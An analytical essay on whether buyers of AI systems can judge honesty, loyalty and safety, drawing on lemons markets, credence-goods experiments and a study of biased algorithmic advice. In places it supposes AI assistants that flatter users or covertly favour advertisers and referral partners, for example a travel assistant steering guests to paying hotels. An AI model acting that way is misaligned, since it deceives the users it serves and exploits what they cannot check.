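# Can AI customers judge what they buy? Informed choice, credence goods and market discipline

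## What must buyers know for their purchases to guide a market?

According to one argument, if AI companies serve whoever pays, competition will over time push AI behavior toward what people want, because a company whose system misleads people or works against them will lose business to one whose system does neither. Economists use the term consumer sovereignty for the general condition in which production follows what consumers choose to buy. The idea is at least as old as Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that consumption is the sole purpose of production. William H. Hutt, an English-born economist and classical liberal, named it in the 1930s.

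For purchases to influence a particular quality of a product, buyers must perceive that one product has more of that quality than another, care about the difference, and switch to the better product or pay extra for it. Sellers must then notice these choices and supply more of the quality.

Suppose one chatbot invents a source in one answer out of fifty, and its rival does so in one out of five hundred. A customer who could see those rates might well pay more for the rival. A customer who cannot see them will choose on price, speed and pleasant manner, and the more careful firm will have spent its money on accuracy for no return. How much the customer cares makes no difference here. Someone who would gladly pay double for accuracy sends sellers the same signal as someone indifferent to it, because neither of them knows which product is the accurate one. Meanwhile the qualities that buyers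 do perceive keep earning revenue, so firms have a reason to shift effort toward those. (In George Akerlof's model of the used-car market the damage goes further, and the good products leave altogether.)

The traditional free-market account answers this worry by assuming that rational consumers will adequately inform themselves before they choose. *Consumer Sovereignty*, an older encyclopedia entry, sets out the account in four steps: consumers know their own wants best, they express those wants through what they buy, profit-seeking firms under strong competition adapt production to those purchases, and government therefore does best to stay out. The assumption about knowledge is part of the second step and is easy to miss. Without it, people can trade freely in a perfectly responsive market and still make deluded choices, so that production follows their purchases without meeting their wants.

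Hutt did not rely on that assumption. Fellner and Spash (2014), in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought*, describe how he compared purchases to votes. They point out that the comparison is imperfect, since the richest buyers cast millions of votes for every one the poorest cast, and nobody needs a majority to get what they want. The second difference arguably favors markets, because people with minority tastes can still find a seller. Hutt also seriously doubted that consumers know their own best interests. He still defended consumer sovereignty, on the political ground that people live together more peacefully when society leaves them wide liberty, whether or not they choose well. Someone could defend a free market in AI on the same ground. But the claim that competition will make AI systems honest or safe is a prediction about results, and it depends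 on buyers being informed.

### Options, and the ability to choose among them

In *Consumer Sovereignty*, Averitt and Lande (1997) argue that consumers are sovereign when competition gives them a range of options and they can choose effectively among them. Antitrust law protects the range of options by stopping price fixing and harmful mergers, while consumer protection law protects their ability to choose by stopping deception and the withholding of material information. They place failures of the first kind in the marketplace and failures of the second kind "inside the consumer's head."

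A market can offer plenty of options but little effective choice. Averitt and Lande cite a 1934 Supreme Court case about sellers who passed off inferior yellow pine as white pine. Their customers had plenty of lumber to choose from but could not reliably pick the kind they meant to buy. Similarly, half a dozen competing chatbots would give buyers options, but it would still be unclear whether anyone could tell which of them was candid.

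The same body of law covers attributes that do not affect how a product works. Averitt and Lande note that the Commission treats a false "Made in U.S.A." label, or a false claim of environmental friendliness, as a harm in itself, because some buyers choose on those grounds and are entitled to. Similarly, a person may want an AI assistant with no hidden sponsor even if a sponsored one gives answers that seem just as useful.

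The textbook model of perfect competition assumes that buyers have perfect knowledge, in its purest form even of the future. Averitt and Lande ask for far less, for "standards of sufficiency rather than standards of perfection." They consider it enough if consumers choose rightly most of the time and unsatisfactory products disappear fairly quickly. Nor do consumers have to reason perfectly. The law should enable them to choose rationally to whatever extent they want to make the effort. It therefore forbids deception, which buyers can hardly guard against, but tolerates "image" advertising, which they could set aside.

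This helps the market view a good deal. Buyers don't have to understand how a language model works to choose one sensibly, just as drivers don't have to understand metallurgy to choose a car. But even the modest standard assumes that buyers discover their mistakes. Unsatisfactory products disappear quickly only if buyers find out that they are unsatisfactory, and concentrating harder helps only if there is something buyers can observe.

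### When ignorance does no harm

Buyers can sensibly stay partly ignorant, because gathering information takes time and effort. A rational buyer gathers more where it is easy to get and where it makes a big difference, and otherwise takes a chance. According to the encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty*, this works well enough as long as adequate information is easy to get, competition is strong enough to drive out inferior brands quickly, and the mistakes buyers make while gaining experience do only slight damage.

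Chatbots do fairly well by that test for everyday purposes. A month's subscription is cheap, switching to a rival is easy, and a bad dinner recipe does little harm. They do worse when someone asks about a drug dose or a contract, where the loss from a single error may exceed years of fees. Two other problems on the entry's list also apply. First, a stream of complicated new products makes it harder to stay informed, and AI companies replace their models often enough that what a customer learned about one may not hold for the next. Second, competition can drive quality down where repeat sales matter little. Most AI products depend on repeat customers, so this is probably less of a problem for them than for, say, house sales.

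Sellers also influence how much buyers know. Anker (2020), in *Autonomy as license to operate*, holds that an exchange is ethically valid only if both sides agree to it knowingly and willingly, but that sellers, who aim to persuade, often have an interest in withholding substantial product information. In one of the paper's examples, the British advertising regulator ruled in 2018 that an advertisement for Eurostar tickets "from as little as £29" was misleading because the company had not made a significant proportion of tickets available at that price. Anker argues that sellers should supply the material facts that their average customer probably lacks. Those facts are obvious for train fares, but it is much less clear what a seller should disclose about the candor of an AI system.

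The marketing scholar N. Craig Smith combines such requirements in a "consumer sovereignty test", which covers the consumer's capability, the information available, and choice. Strength in one part does not make up for weakness in another. The thesis *Ethical purchase behaviour and social responsibility in business* likewise argues that consumer sovereignty requires choice as well as information. A worker who discovers that the office chatbot flatters her has the information but no choice if her employer picked the chatbot.

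Others doubt that buyers of advanced technology can meet any such standard. Sirgy and Su (2000), in *The Ethics of Consumer Sovereignty in an Age of High Tech*, call consumer sovereignty in such an age "more of a fiction than a fact." They argue that high technology is changing the opportunity, ability and motivation of consumers to decide rationally and of firms to compete. They conclude that society cannot rely on consumer choice and needs performance standards for companies instead. The health care version of this argument holds that patients lack the ability, motivation and opportunity to choose care that is both good and cheap, and that providers lack the ability, motivation and opportunity to offer it. These are propositions for researchers to test, not findings.

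Sirgy and Su's claim about a whole sector is too broad to settle much about AI. A customer in 2000 who could not judge the radio chip in a mobile phone could still tell whether the call went through. Since buyers can judge some qualities of a product but not others, it makes more sense to ask whether they can judge each one.

### Search, experience and credence qualities

Economists classify a product's qualities by when, if ever, the buyer can check them. Phillip Nelson defined the first two classes in 1970, and Darby and Karni added the third in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973).

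- A search quality is one that a buyer can check before purchase. Clothes are the usual example: the shopper looks at the coat and tries it on.
- An experience quality shows itself only in use. Nobody knows how a bottle of wine tastes until they open it.
- A credence quality is one that the buyer cannot reliably judge even after use. The standard case is a car repair.

One product can have all three kinds of quality. A shirt's color is a search quality, how well it survives washing is an experience quality, and whether the farmer grew the cotton without pesticides is a credence quality.

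The class of a quality determines how well buyers' choices can discipline sellers. A seller who skimps on a search quality loses the sale immediately. A seller who skimps on an experience quality makes one sale but loses the next, which is a real penalty if customers come back or talk to each other. A seller who skimps on a credence quality may face no penalty at all, because the customer does not know that the quality was poor.

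The literature uses "credence" in two senses, which describe rather different problems. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) includes medical treatment and the provision of software among its prime examples. It distinguishes the two senses as follows.

In one meaning of "credence good", the buyer does not know what she needs but does notice the result. Suppose a car will not start, and a mechanic diagnoses the fault, replaces several parts and bills the owner. She can tell that the car now runs, but not whether one cheap part would have been enough. She may not even be able to tell whether the mechanic really changed the filter listed on the bill. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, remark that the customer still worries after the repair is done and paid for. Wine differs not only in when the buyer learns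 its quality but also in how she values it. A drinker always gets more out of a better wine and can say which quality she prefers at given prices, whereas a car owner gains nothing extra from a better repair than the car needed, and she does not know which repair it needed.

In the term's other meaning, the buyer knows exactly what he wants but never observes whether he got it. Organic food is the common example, along with dolphin-friendly tuna and low-emission electricity. A shopper who wants organic carrots can't tell from the carrots themselves, even after eating them, whether they came from an organic farm.

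The car owner therefore finds out if the mechanic does too little, because the car breaks down, but if he does too much, she goes home satisfied and doesn't find out. The carrot buyer gets no feedback, and only someone who has watched the farm could help him.

There is some evidence that knowledge protects people in the car owner's position. Dulleck and colleagues mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a member of a physician's family to have one of seven major operations. The reason may be that surgeons hesitate to sell unnecessary operations to people who can recognize them, but doctors' families may also be healthier or warier of surgery.

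### Who buys AI

So far "the buyer" has meant one person who pays for a product, uses it and judges it. AI companies have at least four kinds of customer, and most do not fit that description. Here, "customer" means whoever pays for the system, and "user" means whoever operates it.

Subscribers come closest to the simple case, because they pay a monthly fee for a chatbot and use it themselves. They know it mostly from their own conversations, which are a tiny sample of what the system does.

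When advertising pays for a free chatbot, the advertiser is the customer. The encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty* describes a similar case in television. A viewer may believe that he votes for programs by watching them, but the sponsor responds to purchases of its product, which are only loosely linked to watching. The viewer has some influence, because a sponsor has no use for a program without an audience, but less than he thinks. A free user who abandons a chatbot also has some influence on the company, but only as a lost member of the audience.

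Employers buy AI for their staff. Averitt and Lande acknowledge that the "consumers" who need protection are sometimes corporations. A large employer is in many ways a stronger buyer than an individual, because it has specialists who can run trials and negotiate terms. But the employees, who did not choose the system, are the ones who learn what it is like to use every day. They also sometimes want different things from their employer, which might like an assistant that reports on how staff spend their time when the staff might not.

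Developers buy access to a model and build it into products such as a customer-service line or a tutoring app. They are probably the buyers best equipped to judge what they buy, since they can put the same thousand questions to several models and compare the answers. But their incentive is to pay for what their own customers will notice, so they have little commercial reason to insist on a quality those customers cannot perceive, even if the developers could easily measure it.

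A buyer who cannot judge a product can also let someone else judge it. Patients do this with doctors, and the entry on *Consumer Sovereignty* still considers such a patient sovereign, because the doctor decides on the patient's behalf and in the patient's interest. This reasoning holds only if the doctor does so. People who ask an AI system what to buy, what to sign or which medicines to take are delegating in much the same way, and they most need to know how far they can rely on the system.

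The three qualities of an AI system that matter most here are honesty, loyalty and safety. An honest system says what its evidence supports, with the right degree of confidence, and does not mislead the user. A loyal system acts for the user's interests and not covertly for those of the seller, an advertiser or anyone else. A safe system has a low risk of seriously harming the user or others, including in rare or untested situations. Safety poses an extra problem because some of the people it protects are not party to the sale, and a buyer who could see the danger to them might still decline to pay to remove it.

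## What happens when sellers know more than buyers?

A market can fail even when buyers value the goods more than their owners do. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed how this happens with used cars. Someone who has driven a car for a year has a fair idea whether it is good or a "lemon", meaning a defective car. A buyer cannot tell the two apart, so both have to sell at the same price, and at that price the owner of a good car may prefer to keep it.

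### Akerlof's example

In Akerlof's example, the quality of the cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so if everyone could see quality and buyers had enough money, every car would be sold. But only the owners can see it. Buyers know how quality varies across all the cars, but have to guess the quality of each one.

Suppose the price is 1. Owners who value their cars at more than 1 won't sell, so the cars on offer range in quality from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. A buyer values a car of average quality at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so nobody will pay 1. Cutting the price to 0.75 doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw too. Average quality falls to 0.375, which a buyer values at about 0.56.

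The same thing happens at every price. At any price p up to 2, the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2, which buyers value at 0.75p, a quarter less than the price. Above 2, every owner would sell, but the average car would be worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So no car sells, even though for every car there is some price that would suit both its owner and a buyer. With quality spread out like this, buyers would have to value cars at twice what the owners do before any trade could start.

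Akerlof contrasts this with a market in which both sides have the same information. If everyone can see quality, each car sells for between 1 and 1.5 times its quality. If nobody can, everyone judges a car by the average quality, 1, so owners will accept any price above 1 and buyers will pay up to 1.5. Either way, the cars go to the people who value them more, and the gain averages half a unit per car. So ignorance alone does not stop trade. Trade breaks down because the owners of the best cars know how good they are and withdraw them from sale.

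This distinction matters for AI because developers may be unsure how safe their systems are. If developers know no more than their customers, Akerlof's unraveling does not occur and sales go ahead. But customers still cannot pay extra for the safer system, because neither side knows which system is safer.

Akerlof also uses the example to work out the cost of dishonesty. That cost includes what cheated customers lose and the honest trade that never takes place because sellers who pass off bad goods as good ones drive legitimate business away. In the example, the lost trade accounts for the entire half unit per car.

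Total collapse is an extreme case. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a simpler version with two qualities in *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), its background paper to the economics prize that Akerlof shared. In this version, the outcome depends on how common the poor product is. Suppose buyers value a good product at $100 and a poor one at $40, and sellers of the good product will not accept less than $80. If half the products are poor, buyers will pay at most the average value, $70, and the good ones leave the market. If only a quarter are poor, buyers will pay up to $85 and the good ones stay.

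AI companies do find buyers. Unlike a car owner, a company can sell a good model without giving it up, and it has little reason to keep the model off the market because the price is only average. Its main choice comes earlier, when it decides how much to spend on making the model candid or safe. Akerlof's argument applies to that choice too. He points out that when buyers judge a product by the average for its kind, the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers. A company that makes its chatbot more truthful in ways customers cannot see improves the reputation of chatbots in general, and its rivals get most of the benefit.

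Markets have ways of coping with this, and Akerlof lists several:

- Guarantees move the risk of poor quality from the buyer to the seller.
- Brand names give disappointed customers a way to retaliate, since they can avoid the brand in future.
- Chains do the same for customers who are passing through. Akerlof observes that American chain restaurants mostly stand on highways between cities, where few customers know the local places.
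- Licensing and certification, as for doctors and barbers, tell the buyer that someone has reached a certain level of proficiency.

He also mentions merchants who can recognize good cars and vouch for them. These merchants can earn up to the difference between what owners and buyers think a car is worth.

A customer has to notice a fault before he can claim on a guarantee or abandon a brand, so guarantees and brands suit experience qualities, such as how long a washing machine lasts. Certification can work for a quality that the customer never observes, provided that the certifier can observe it and is honest. Akerlof warns that such institutions tend to be large, so power may concentrate in them "with ill consequences of their own".

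### Experts who diagnose and then sell

A used-car buyer at least knows that he wants a good car, but a car owner relies on a mechanic to tell her what she needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer built a model of her situation that brings together most of the earlier work. In the model, the customer has either a minor problem or a major one. A simple treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an extensive treatment fixes either but costs more to provide. The expert finds out which problem the customer has, but the customer knows only how likely each one is.

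The expert can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment means giving the simple treatment to someone with a major problem. Overtreatment means giving the extensive treatment to someone with a minor problem. Overcharging means giving the simple treatment to someone with a minor problem but billing for the extensive one.

| | Minor problem | Major problem |
|---|---|---|
| Expert gives simple treatment | Fixed, though the bill may be for the extensive one (overcharging) | Not fixed (undertreatment) |
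| Expert gives extensive treatment | Fixed, at needless cost (overtreatment) | Fixed |

An AI company is in a similar position to the expert when it receives a question. It can use too little computation on a hard question, use more than an easy one needs, or bill a developer for a better model than the one that answered. In one respect its customers are worse off than the car owner, because she knows when her car won't start, while they may not find out for years that an answer about a contract was wrong.

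Two safeguards matter most in the model. The first is verifiability, which means the customer can prove which treatment she received, though not whether it was the right one. This stops overcharging, because the expert cannot bill for work he did not do. Dulleck and Kerschbamer illustrate it with the familiar advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The second is liability, which obliges the expert to supply a treatment good enough to fix the problem. This stops undertreatment, the only kind of cheating that leaves the customer with a visible failure to complain about.

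Neither safeguard prevents every kind of cheating. An expert who is liable but whose work nobody can check will overcharge rather than overtreat, because he can collect the higher fee without doing the extra work. If the customer can check the work, the expert can't overcharge, but a dishonest one may do unnecessary work instead.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer nevertheless show that prices alone will keep experts honest about treatment if three conditions hold:

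1. Customers are alike in their odds of having the major problem and in what a cure is worth to them.
2. Once the expert has made the diagnosis, the customer stays for the treatment, because diagnosing the problem again elsewhere would cost too much.
3. Either verifiability or liability holds, or both do.

An example shows how prices can do this. Suppose the simple treatment costs the expert 2 and the extensive one costs 6, a cure is worth 10 to the customer, and half of customers need the simple treatment while the other half need the extensive one.

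Under verifiability, the expert's recommendation depends on his profit from each treatment. If he charges 6 for the simple treatment and 8 for the extensive one, he makes 4 on the first and 2 on the second, so he will always recommend the simple one. If he charges 6 and 10, he makes 4 on either and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. Customers can work this out from the price list and will pay more to an expert whose prices give him no motive to cheat, so he profits by setting such prices. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that garages that charge the same hourly rate for every job may be doing roughly this.

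Under liability, the expert must cure the problem. He will charge his higher price, say 8, whichever treatment he provides, and customers expect this, so they treat 8 as a flat fee. Since he gets 8 either way, he picks the cheapest treatment that works, which is also the right one. He may misdescribe the work on the bill, but the customer gets the treatment she needs at the price she expected.

With neither safeguard, the expert always gives the simple treatment and bills for the extensive one. That cures only half of his customers, so a visit is worth 5 to them on average. If the expert would need to charge more than that to open, the market closes, much as it does for Akerlof's cars.

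The other two conditions also matter. When some customers are more likely than others to have the major problem, a monopolist whose work they can check may offer careful diagnosis only to those who probably have a minor problem. It sells the rest the extensive treatment, which some of them do not need, at a bargain price without a serious diagnosis. And when second opinions are cheap, experts cannot sustain the flat fee. A rival can attract the minor cases by offering only the simple treatment at a lower price, which leaves the flat-fee experts with the expensive cases. Experts then specialize, and some customers pay for two diagnoses.

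Honest pricing under verifiability also requires customers to know what each treatment costs the expert, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call "obviously a very strong assumption". A chatbot subscriber would have to know what the company spends to answer an easy question and a hard one. The model also assumes that an expert who would earn the same from each treatment chooses the right one.

### Testing the model with people

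Dulleck and colleagues tested these predictions with 936 students, who played for real money in groups of four buyers and four sellers over 16 rounds. The costs and values were those given above, and anyone who did not trade in a round received 1.6 points. The researchers switched liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on and off in every combination, which made 16 conditions. With reputation, buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before, but could not see how those sellers had treated others. With competition, buyers could choose among four sellers after seeing all their prices.

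Theory predicted no trade without liability or verifiability, and perfect efficiency with either one. The table gives the results for ten of the conditions. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved. The undertreatment rate covers only buyers who traded and needed the high-quality service.

| Condition | Trade | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
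|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | impossible |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | impossible | 75% |
| Both safeguards | 82% | 81% | impossible | impossible |
| Neither safeguard, with reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% | 62% |
| Neither safeguard, with competition | 73% | 13% | 73% | 79% |
| Neither safeguard, with reputation and competition | 85% | 14% | 64% | 62% |
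| Verifiability, with competition | 88% | 34% | 53% | impossible |
| Verifiability, with reputation and competition | 93% | 46% | 36% | impossible |
| Liability, with competition | 99% | 92% | impossible | 70% |

Liability worked almost as well as theory predicted. Buyers traded because they could count on a cure. Sellers overcharged three times out of four, but the difference between the two prices was usually small.

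Verifiability alone achieved nothing, apparently because sellers did not set the prices that the theory requires. Only about 4 percent of their price lists gave the same profit on both services. The most common list charged 6 for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one. Those prices would have split the gains equally between the buyer and an honest seller, but they made the cheap service more profitable. Even sellers whose prices gave equal profits often cheated. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 from either service, while a buyer who needs only the cheap one gains 6 if he gets it and 2 if he gets the expensive one. Sellers with these prices sold such buyers the expensive service 38 percent of the time. Dulleck and colleagues think some sellers disliked seeing the buyer come out ahead and chose the service that gave both the same gain.

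Without safeguards, reputation increased trade from 45 to 63 percent and reduced overcharging, but sellers undertreated just as often and efficiency did not rise significantly. Buyers in this condition earned an average of 0.75 points a round, less than half of what they would have received by staying out of the market. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that being able to recognize sellers may have made buyers too trusting. Buyers did react to failures they noticed. In the conditions without liability, 57 percent traded again after adequate service, compared with 32 percent after undertreatment. But a buyer who needed only the cheap service could not discover that the seller was dishonest.

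Other experiments support this explanation. Huck, Lünser and Tyran had earlier found that reputation had a large effect in markets for experience goods. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that it had a smaller effect in their own market because cheating could go undetected, which made a good reputation less valuable.

Without safeguards, competition lowered the average price from about 7.1 to 5.4 and brought many more buyers into the market, but the service they got was no better. Dulleck and colleagues conclude that competition does not increase efficiency without liability, but in their own figures it roughly doubled efficiency, from 16 to 34 percent, where buyers could verify what they received. Adding reputation raised efficiency to 46 percent. That is still far below what liability achieved alone, but it suggests that competition is more effective when buyers can check something.

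Even without safeguards, 27 percent of sellers supplied the appropriate quality in all 16 rounds, although they could have earned more by cheating. This figure covers the service they provided, not whether they billed honestly for it. A similar share always supplied the cheap service and charged the high price. AI companies may likewise differ in whether they exploit what their customers cannot see, and buyers will have difficulty telling which kind they are dealing with.

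I would be a mistake to carry the liability result straight over to AI.

The laboratory software prevented sellers from undertreating. Outside the laboratory, someone has to notice the failure, prove it and show that the seller caused it. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that this is often hard even in medicine, where a patient may know that she is still in pain but be unable to prove it to a court. In the experiment, buyers also paid more where sellers were liable. When sellers were liable and also had to compete, they cut their prices so far that on average they would have earned more by not trading.

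### Can informed buyers protect the rest?

The discussion so far has assumed that all buyers are equally ignorant, but in most real markets some know much more than others. The main reply to the pessimistic view is that well-informed buyers protect everyone else. A shop that cannot tell careful shoppers from careless ones has to offer both the same deal, so it will lose the careful shoppers if the deal is bad enough to exploit the careless ones.

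*Bargains and Ripoffs* (Stiglitz and Salop, 1977) modeled this idea formally. As *A Model of Sales* (Varian, 1980) describes it, informed consumers know all the prices and always go to a low-priced store, while uninformed consumers know nothing about prices. The protection is not always complete, since one possible outcome is a market with two prices, the competitive one and a higher one (Gilgenbach, 2009).

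Schwartz and Wilde argue in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979) that regulators should ask whether enough consumers compare offers to keep the market competitive, not whether the typical consumer is well informed. In the debate over the American law on disclosing the cost of credit, Senator Paul Douglas had claimed that 10 percent of buyers would be enough, and a national commission had put the figure at between a third and a half, but neither justified its number.

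Schwartz and Wilde used clothes dryers to illustrate how many customers must compare prices to keep a price competitive. Suppose a dryer costs a shop $200, the competitive price is $400, and nobody will pay more than $500. A shop that sells 300 dryers at $400 makes $60,000, which just covers its fixed costs. If it raises the price to $500, it loses everyone who compares prices and makes $300 on each of the others. If a third of its customers compare, it sells 200 dryers and makes $60,000 again, so it gains nothing. A third is therefore enough to hold the price at $400, and surveys suggested that at least 35 percent of people buying such goods visited two or more shops.

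The share of customers who must compare depends on how much a seller can gain from those who don't. If careless buyers would pay up to $1,000 for a dryer, three quarters of customers would have to compare.

A similar calculation for quality is fairly encouraging about AI. Suppose a company makes a profit of $10 a month from each subscriber and could save another $2 by skimping on accuracy. Skimping would reduce its total profit if more than one in six subscribers noticed and left. If a company made a large profit per customer and could save little by skimping, a small share of vigilant customers would be enough to keep it careful. Developers who systematically test a model might protect ordinary subscribers who use the same one.

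But the argument depends on several conditions, and Armstrong (2014), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, surveys models in which they fail.

Informed customers protect uninformed ones only if sellers can't treat the two groups differently. If informed customers buy through a comparison website and the rest walk into a shop, a seller can charge the first group a competitive price and the second a monopoly price. The Swiss figures on surgery may be an example, since surgeons could operate less often on doctors' families without changing how they treated anyone else. An AI company can also separate its customers by giving developers one version of a model and free users another. Even a single version could respond differently to informed and uninformed users, because people's questions often reveal how much they know.

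People who shop around must also want roughly the same things as those who don't, as Schwartz and Wilde assume. Programmers who compare models on coding may not help a lonely teenager who needs a chatbot that won't flatter him.

Enough people must become informed, but each has a reason to leave it to others. Armstrong shows that when information costs something, too few people acquire it, because they don't count the benefit to everyone else. Rules meant to protect buyers can make this worse. In one of his examples, two sellers offer an item that costs nothing to make and is worth 1 to every buyer, and finding out both prices costs a buyer 0.05. About 95 percent of buyers do so, and buyers spend about 0.1 on average, including the cost of finding out. If the government then caps the price at 0.5, buyers gain less from comparing prices, so the share who do so falls to 74 percent and average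 spending rises to 0.17.

Sellers can also reduce the number of informed buyers, for example by presenting prices in different formats that are hard to compare. Informed buyers sometimes gain from other people's ignorance, which Armstrong calls a "ripoff externality". A firm may attract everyone with a low headline price and recover the money through extra charges that only unwary customers pay. Savvy customers then get a subsidized product and have no reason to complain.

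The most serious difficulty for honesty, safety and loyalty is that there may be no informed minority. People who shop around for dryers can read the price tag. Schwartz and Wilde mostly limit their argument to cases where consumers know at least vaguely what their options are, and set aside cases such as a drug with unsuspected side effects. If no customer can tell that a chatbot favors an advertiser, none will leave because of it, however many compare chatbots.

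### Competition when buyers see only hints of quality

Buyers can have partial information about quality. In the 2011 experiment, buyers saw only prices before they chose, whereas someone choosing a chatbot can at least try a few questions first. Wolitzky (2026), in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, analyzes what competition can achieve when buyers have such partial information.

The model assumes a fixed price, as is often the case in procurement and insured health care. A flat monthly subscription is similar. Each seller decides what quality to supply, and better quality costs more to provide. A buyer then gets a noisy impression of each seller's product and chooses one or none.

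If buyers always bought from a single seller, it would cut quality as far as possible. So they have to walk away whenever their impression of the product falls below some threshold, even though a good product sometimes makes a bad impression. With more sellers, one that cuts quality is less likely to make the best impression, so buyers can lower the threshold without encouraging sellers to cut quality. More of them then buy, and quality stays the same. Wolitzky calls this the trust effect. Once there are enough sellers, or impressions are accurate enough, buyers always buy from whoever impresses them most, and further competition raises quality.

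All active sellers in this market end up supplying the same quality, so a buyer's better impression of one product is not evidence that it is better. A single buyer could do just as well by picking at random, but if all buyers did so, sellers would have no reason to maintain quality.

When buyers' impressions of quality are too noisy, there is no trade, however many sellers enter. The outcome depends on how much a small improvement in quality raises the chance of making an excellent impression, compared with how much that improvement costs the seller relative to its profit. This adds to the division into search, experience and credence qualities. Competition can improve a chatbot's accuracy even if customers cannot measure it, provided their impressions respond to accuracy strongly enough to repay the company for supplying it.

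Wolitzky's result is purely theoretical. It assumes that buyers understand sellers' incentives, and it focuses on the most efficient of several possible outcomes. It also treats quality as a single trait, whereas people may keep buying a chatbot for its speed and fluency even if they don't know how honest it is. Its most important assumption for AI is that better products tend to make better impressions. If flattery impresses users more than candor does, choosing the most impressive chatbot rewards flattery, and more competition could make the problem worse.

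## Which qualities of an AI system can a customer check?

A customer can look up what a chatbot costs and get an idea of its speed and tone from a few free questions. She has to give it a real task to find out whether it can write a working program. If she asks whether two medicines are safe together, she may never learn whether the answer was right. Similarly, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) write in *AI as a Credence Good* that users can usually see price, speed and interface but often cannot verify reliability even after use.

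For a user with no special knowledge, the main qualities fall into these classes:

| Quality | What the user would have to do to check it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Read the price list | Search |
| Speed and tone | Try a few questions | Search |
| Code that passes its tests | Run the tests | Experience |
| A booking that goes through | Turn up at the restaurant | Experience |
| Accuracy on subjects she doesn't know | Research the question herself or pay an expert | Credence |
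| Honesty | Compare what the system said with the evidence it had | Credence |
| Loyalty | Compare its advice with that of a disinterested adviser | Credence |
| Safety | See how it behaves in rare situations, most of which she will never meet | Credence |

Honesty is harder to check than accuracy. A false answer may result from misleading evidence rather than dishonesty, and a dishonest system can still be right by luck. If a chatbot says it is 90 percent sure of something that turns out to be false, this may be the one time in ten it should expect to be wrong. To find out whether its confidence is justified, the user would have to record many such answers and check whether each was true.

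An AI system can be disloyal without the customer seeing any sign of it. Suppose a travel assistant recommends a hotel that pays for referrals. The guest has a pleasant stay and never hears of a cheaper, better hotel nearby. Similarly, a car owner may be satisfied with a repair the car didn't need.

Whether something is a search, experience or credence quality also depends on the user and the task. A pharmacist can immediately spot a wrong drug dose in a chatbot's answer, but her patient cannot. For the pharmacist, the accuracy of such answers is therefore an experience quality, or a search quality if she tests the chatbot before subscribing. Judging a translation requires reading both languages, which the people who most need one cannot do. Code that passes its tests may still contain a security hole. A specialist might find it by reading the code, but an ordinary programmer might not discover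 it until someone breaks in.

Tasks differ in how soon a customer can tell whether an answer was right. Anyone can check a forecast of tomorrow's weather within a day, but advice on saving for retirement may take thirty years to prove right or wrong, and by then luck in the markets will have made the advice harder to judge. Some answers are also much easier to check than to produce. A user who could never solve a hard sudoku can confirm the solution in a minute, and she can look up whether a source that a chatbot cites exists.

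So whether something is a credence quality depends partly on how hard it is to check, and a buyer can judge some credence qualities if she goes to enough trouble. But people tend to ask for help with what they don't know, so they are likely to rely on AI most where its answers are hardest for them to check.

### An experiment with biased advice

In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) tested whether people can judge an algorithm's advice by using it. They recruited 1,263 people online and asked them to guess the number of dots in each of 16 pictures. Each picture had between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds allowed. For each picture, participants made a first guess, saw the algorithm's estimate, and then made a final guess. A perfect guess earned 15 cents, and the payment fell as the error grew.

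The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas and scaled the result up to the whole picture. But the researchers had packed the dots more densely in the center and made the algorithm sample only from the edges, so its estimate was always too low. In the first round, the picture had about 1,600 dots, the algorithm's estimate was about 600, and a typical first guess was about 400.

One group received no explanation of the algorithm and never learned the right answers. In all 16 rounds, even the first, when they had no experience of the algorithm, these participants' final guesses were on average closer to its estimate than their initial guesses had been. Even people whose initial guess lay between the algorithm's estimate and the truth moved toward the estimate, and so away from the truth. Some participants noticed the bias. One wrote that the algorithm "consistently underestimated the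 number of dots", while another "figured that it was overestimating".

A second group saw which areas the algorithm had sampled and read how it worked. A third learned the correct number after each round, and a fourth got both kinds of help. The table shows how far a typical final guess was from the advice and from the truth. The figures are converted from the researchers' logarithms, and a factor of 2 means the guess was half or double the number it is compared with.

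| Help given | Distance from the advice | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | factor of 1.5 | factor of 2.5 |
| Explanation | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Correct answers | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The explanation made people rely on the algorithm less, but their guesses got worse. They seem to have realized that the advice was biased without having anything better to use instead. Some of the decline came from participants who entered very low numbers, often zero. When the researchers excluded guesses below 100, the decline was smaller but did not disappear. In a revised version of *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) therefore conclude only that explanation did not improve performance and may have hurt it.

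Receiving the correct answers helped people a good deal, but they may have learned more about estimating dots than about the algorithm. Once they knew that the last picture had 1,600 dots, they could judge fairly well whether the next had more or fewer. No group received correct answers without advice, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The evidence that algorithmic advice is a credence good is weaker than the title of the 2022 paper suggests. Participants without help could judge the algorithm's estimate only against their own guess. In the first round the estimate was too low, but the typical guess was even lower, so a participant who trusted her own guess would have concluded that the algorithm's estimate was too high. In 14 of the 16 rounds the algorithm was closer to the truth than the group's first guesses were on average, so most of these participants had good reason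 to rely on it. The 2025 version moves the credence-good analysis to an appendix and warns that such results depend heavily on the task.

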